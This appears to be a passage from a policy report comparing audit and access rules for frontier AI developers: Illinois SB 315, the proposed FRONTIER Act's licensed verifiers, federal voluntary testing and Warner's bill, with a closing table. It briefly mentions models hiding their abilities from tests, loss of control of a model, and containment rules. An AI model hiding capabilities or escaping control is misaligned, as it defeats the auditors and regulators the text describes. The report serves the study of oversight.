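Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that most of the act's definitions closely follow California's. The main addition is that it requires an annual independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it in later negotiations, according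 to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

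The version that the Illinois General Assembly passed gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for this task, including unredacted copies of anything the developer has published in shortened form. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to compare a thousand pages of test reports with the company's public summary.

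The law does not specify whether "materials" include the model or conversations with staff. An auditor could use records to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. To check whether those tests would have caught a model hiding its abilities, the auditor would need to fine-tune the model, but the developer could object that this goes beyond a compliance audit.

The penalties are also small. A developer that fails to have a proper audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation (0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold) and up to $3 million for each later one.

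A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office set the level of access that developers must give accredited verifiers. The office could then adopt something like the graded scales of access and assurance that researchers have proposed.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors broader access than Illinois does. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

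An IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, as well as whether the developer keeps its promises. It could demand "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary, including information about models that only staff use. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it.

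The bill also borrows the idea of a scope limitation by requiring an IVO to describe in its report any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

An IVO could have asked the questions about OpenAI's safeguards that the company's agreement with METR had ruled out. The bill also counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours.

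The developer would still choose and pay its IVO, although the government could revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence. Licensed IVOs would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Investors can sue an accounting firm for a careless audit, which gives the firm a reason to insist on seeing the evidence. The bill would weaken that incentive for IVOs, perhaps because few organisations would otherwise accept the risk of being sued.

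Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill and expect insurers to start relying on IVOs' findings. That reliance could matter more than the fines, because if insurers refused to cover a developer without a satisfactory report, the developer would need the verifier's opinion much as a public company needs its auditor's. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many duties the bill would give a new Commerce Department official and criticises how little the bill does to set up the office.

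The bill may not become law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill passed, it would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on these risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets.

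### Voluntary testing for the federal government

Federal testing currently depends on the developers' consent. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government rather than as an independent evaluator.

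An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. In August, Semafor reported that officials had briefed a handful of companies on the framework for these reviews but would not publish it. Some in the industry feared that other companies would not take part because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Outsiders also cannot tell whether testers ran only a few queries on a model that passed or spent weeks fine-tuning it.

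Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill that would make access compulsory. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Refusal would cost at least $100,000 a day. But the agency could not block a release or order changes, and the bill would give private auditors no access. King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

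### Who can demand what

The table separates private auditors from public authorities because a regulator's power to see a model helps an outside auditor only if the regulator appoints that auditor or shares its findings.

| Rule and status | Who examines | What they may see | Who chooses the examiner | If the company refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private auditors** | | | | |
| Financial audit, in force | Accounting firm | Books, records and explanations from staff | Usually shareholders or a committee of the board | Qualified opinion, disclaimer or resignation; in Britain, possible prosecution |
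| Local Law 144, in force | Independent auditor | Hiring data; access to the tool not specified | Employer or software vendor | No audit, so the employer cannot legally use the tool |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37, in force | Independent audit firm | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions | Platform | Auditor explains the gap; fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Act, notified bodies, for some high-risk systems | Authorised body, often private | Documents and data; the trained model as a last resort | Developer | No certificate, so no legal sale |
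| EU code of practice, voluntary | Outside evaluator | "Adequate" access | Developer | Evaluator has no right to insist; the AI Office may step in |
| SB 53, in force | No auditor required | No right of access | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | Materials reasonably necessary | Developer | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, if there is no proper audit |
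| FRONTIER Act, bill | Annual auditor; licensed IVO for the largest developers | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Developer; for an IVO, from those with a licence | Fine of up to $1 million a day; IVO reports the limitation |
| **Public authorities** | | | | |
| AI Act, Article 74, for high-risk systems | National authority | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | Government | Penalties under national law |
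| AI Act, Article 92, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office or experts it appoints | Model through an API or other means; source code | Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal testing, voluntary | Government testers | Whatever the developer agrees to; framework unpublished | Government | No penalty |
| Warner's bill | National Security Agency | Weights and software needed to run the model | Government | Fine of at least $100,000 a day |
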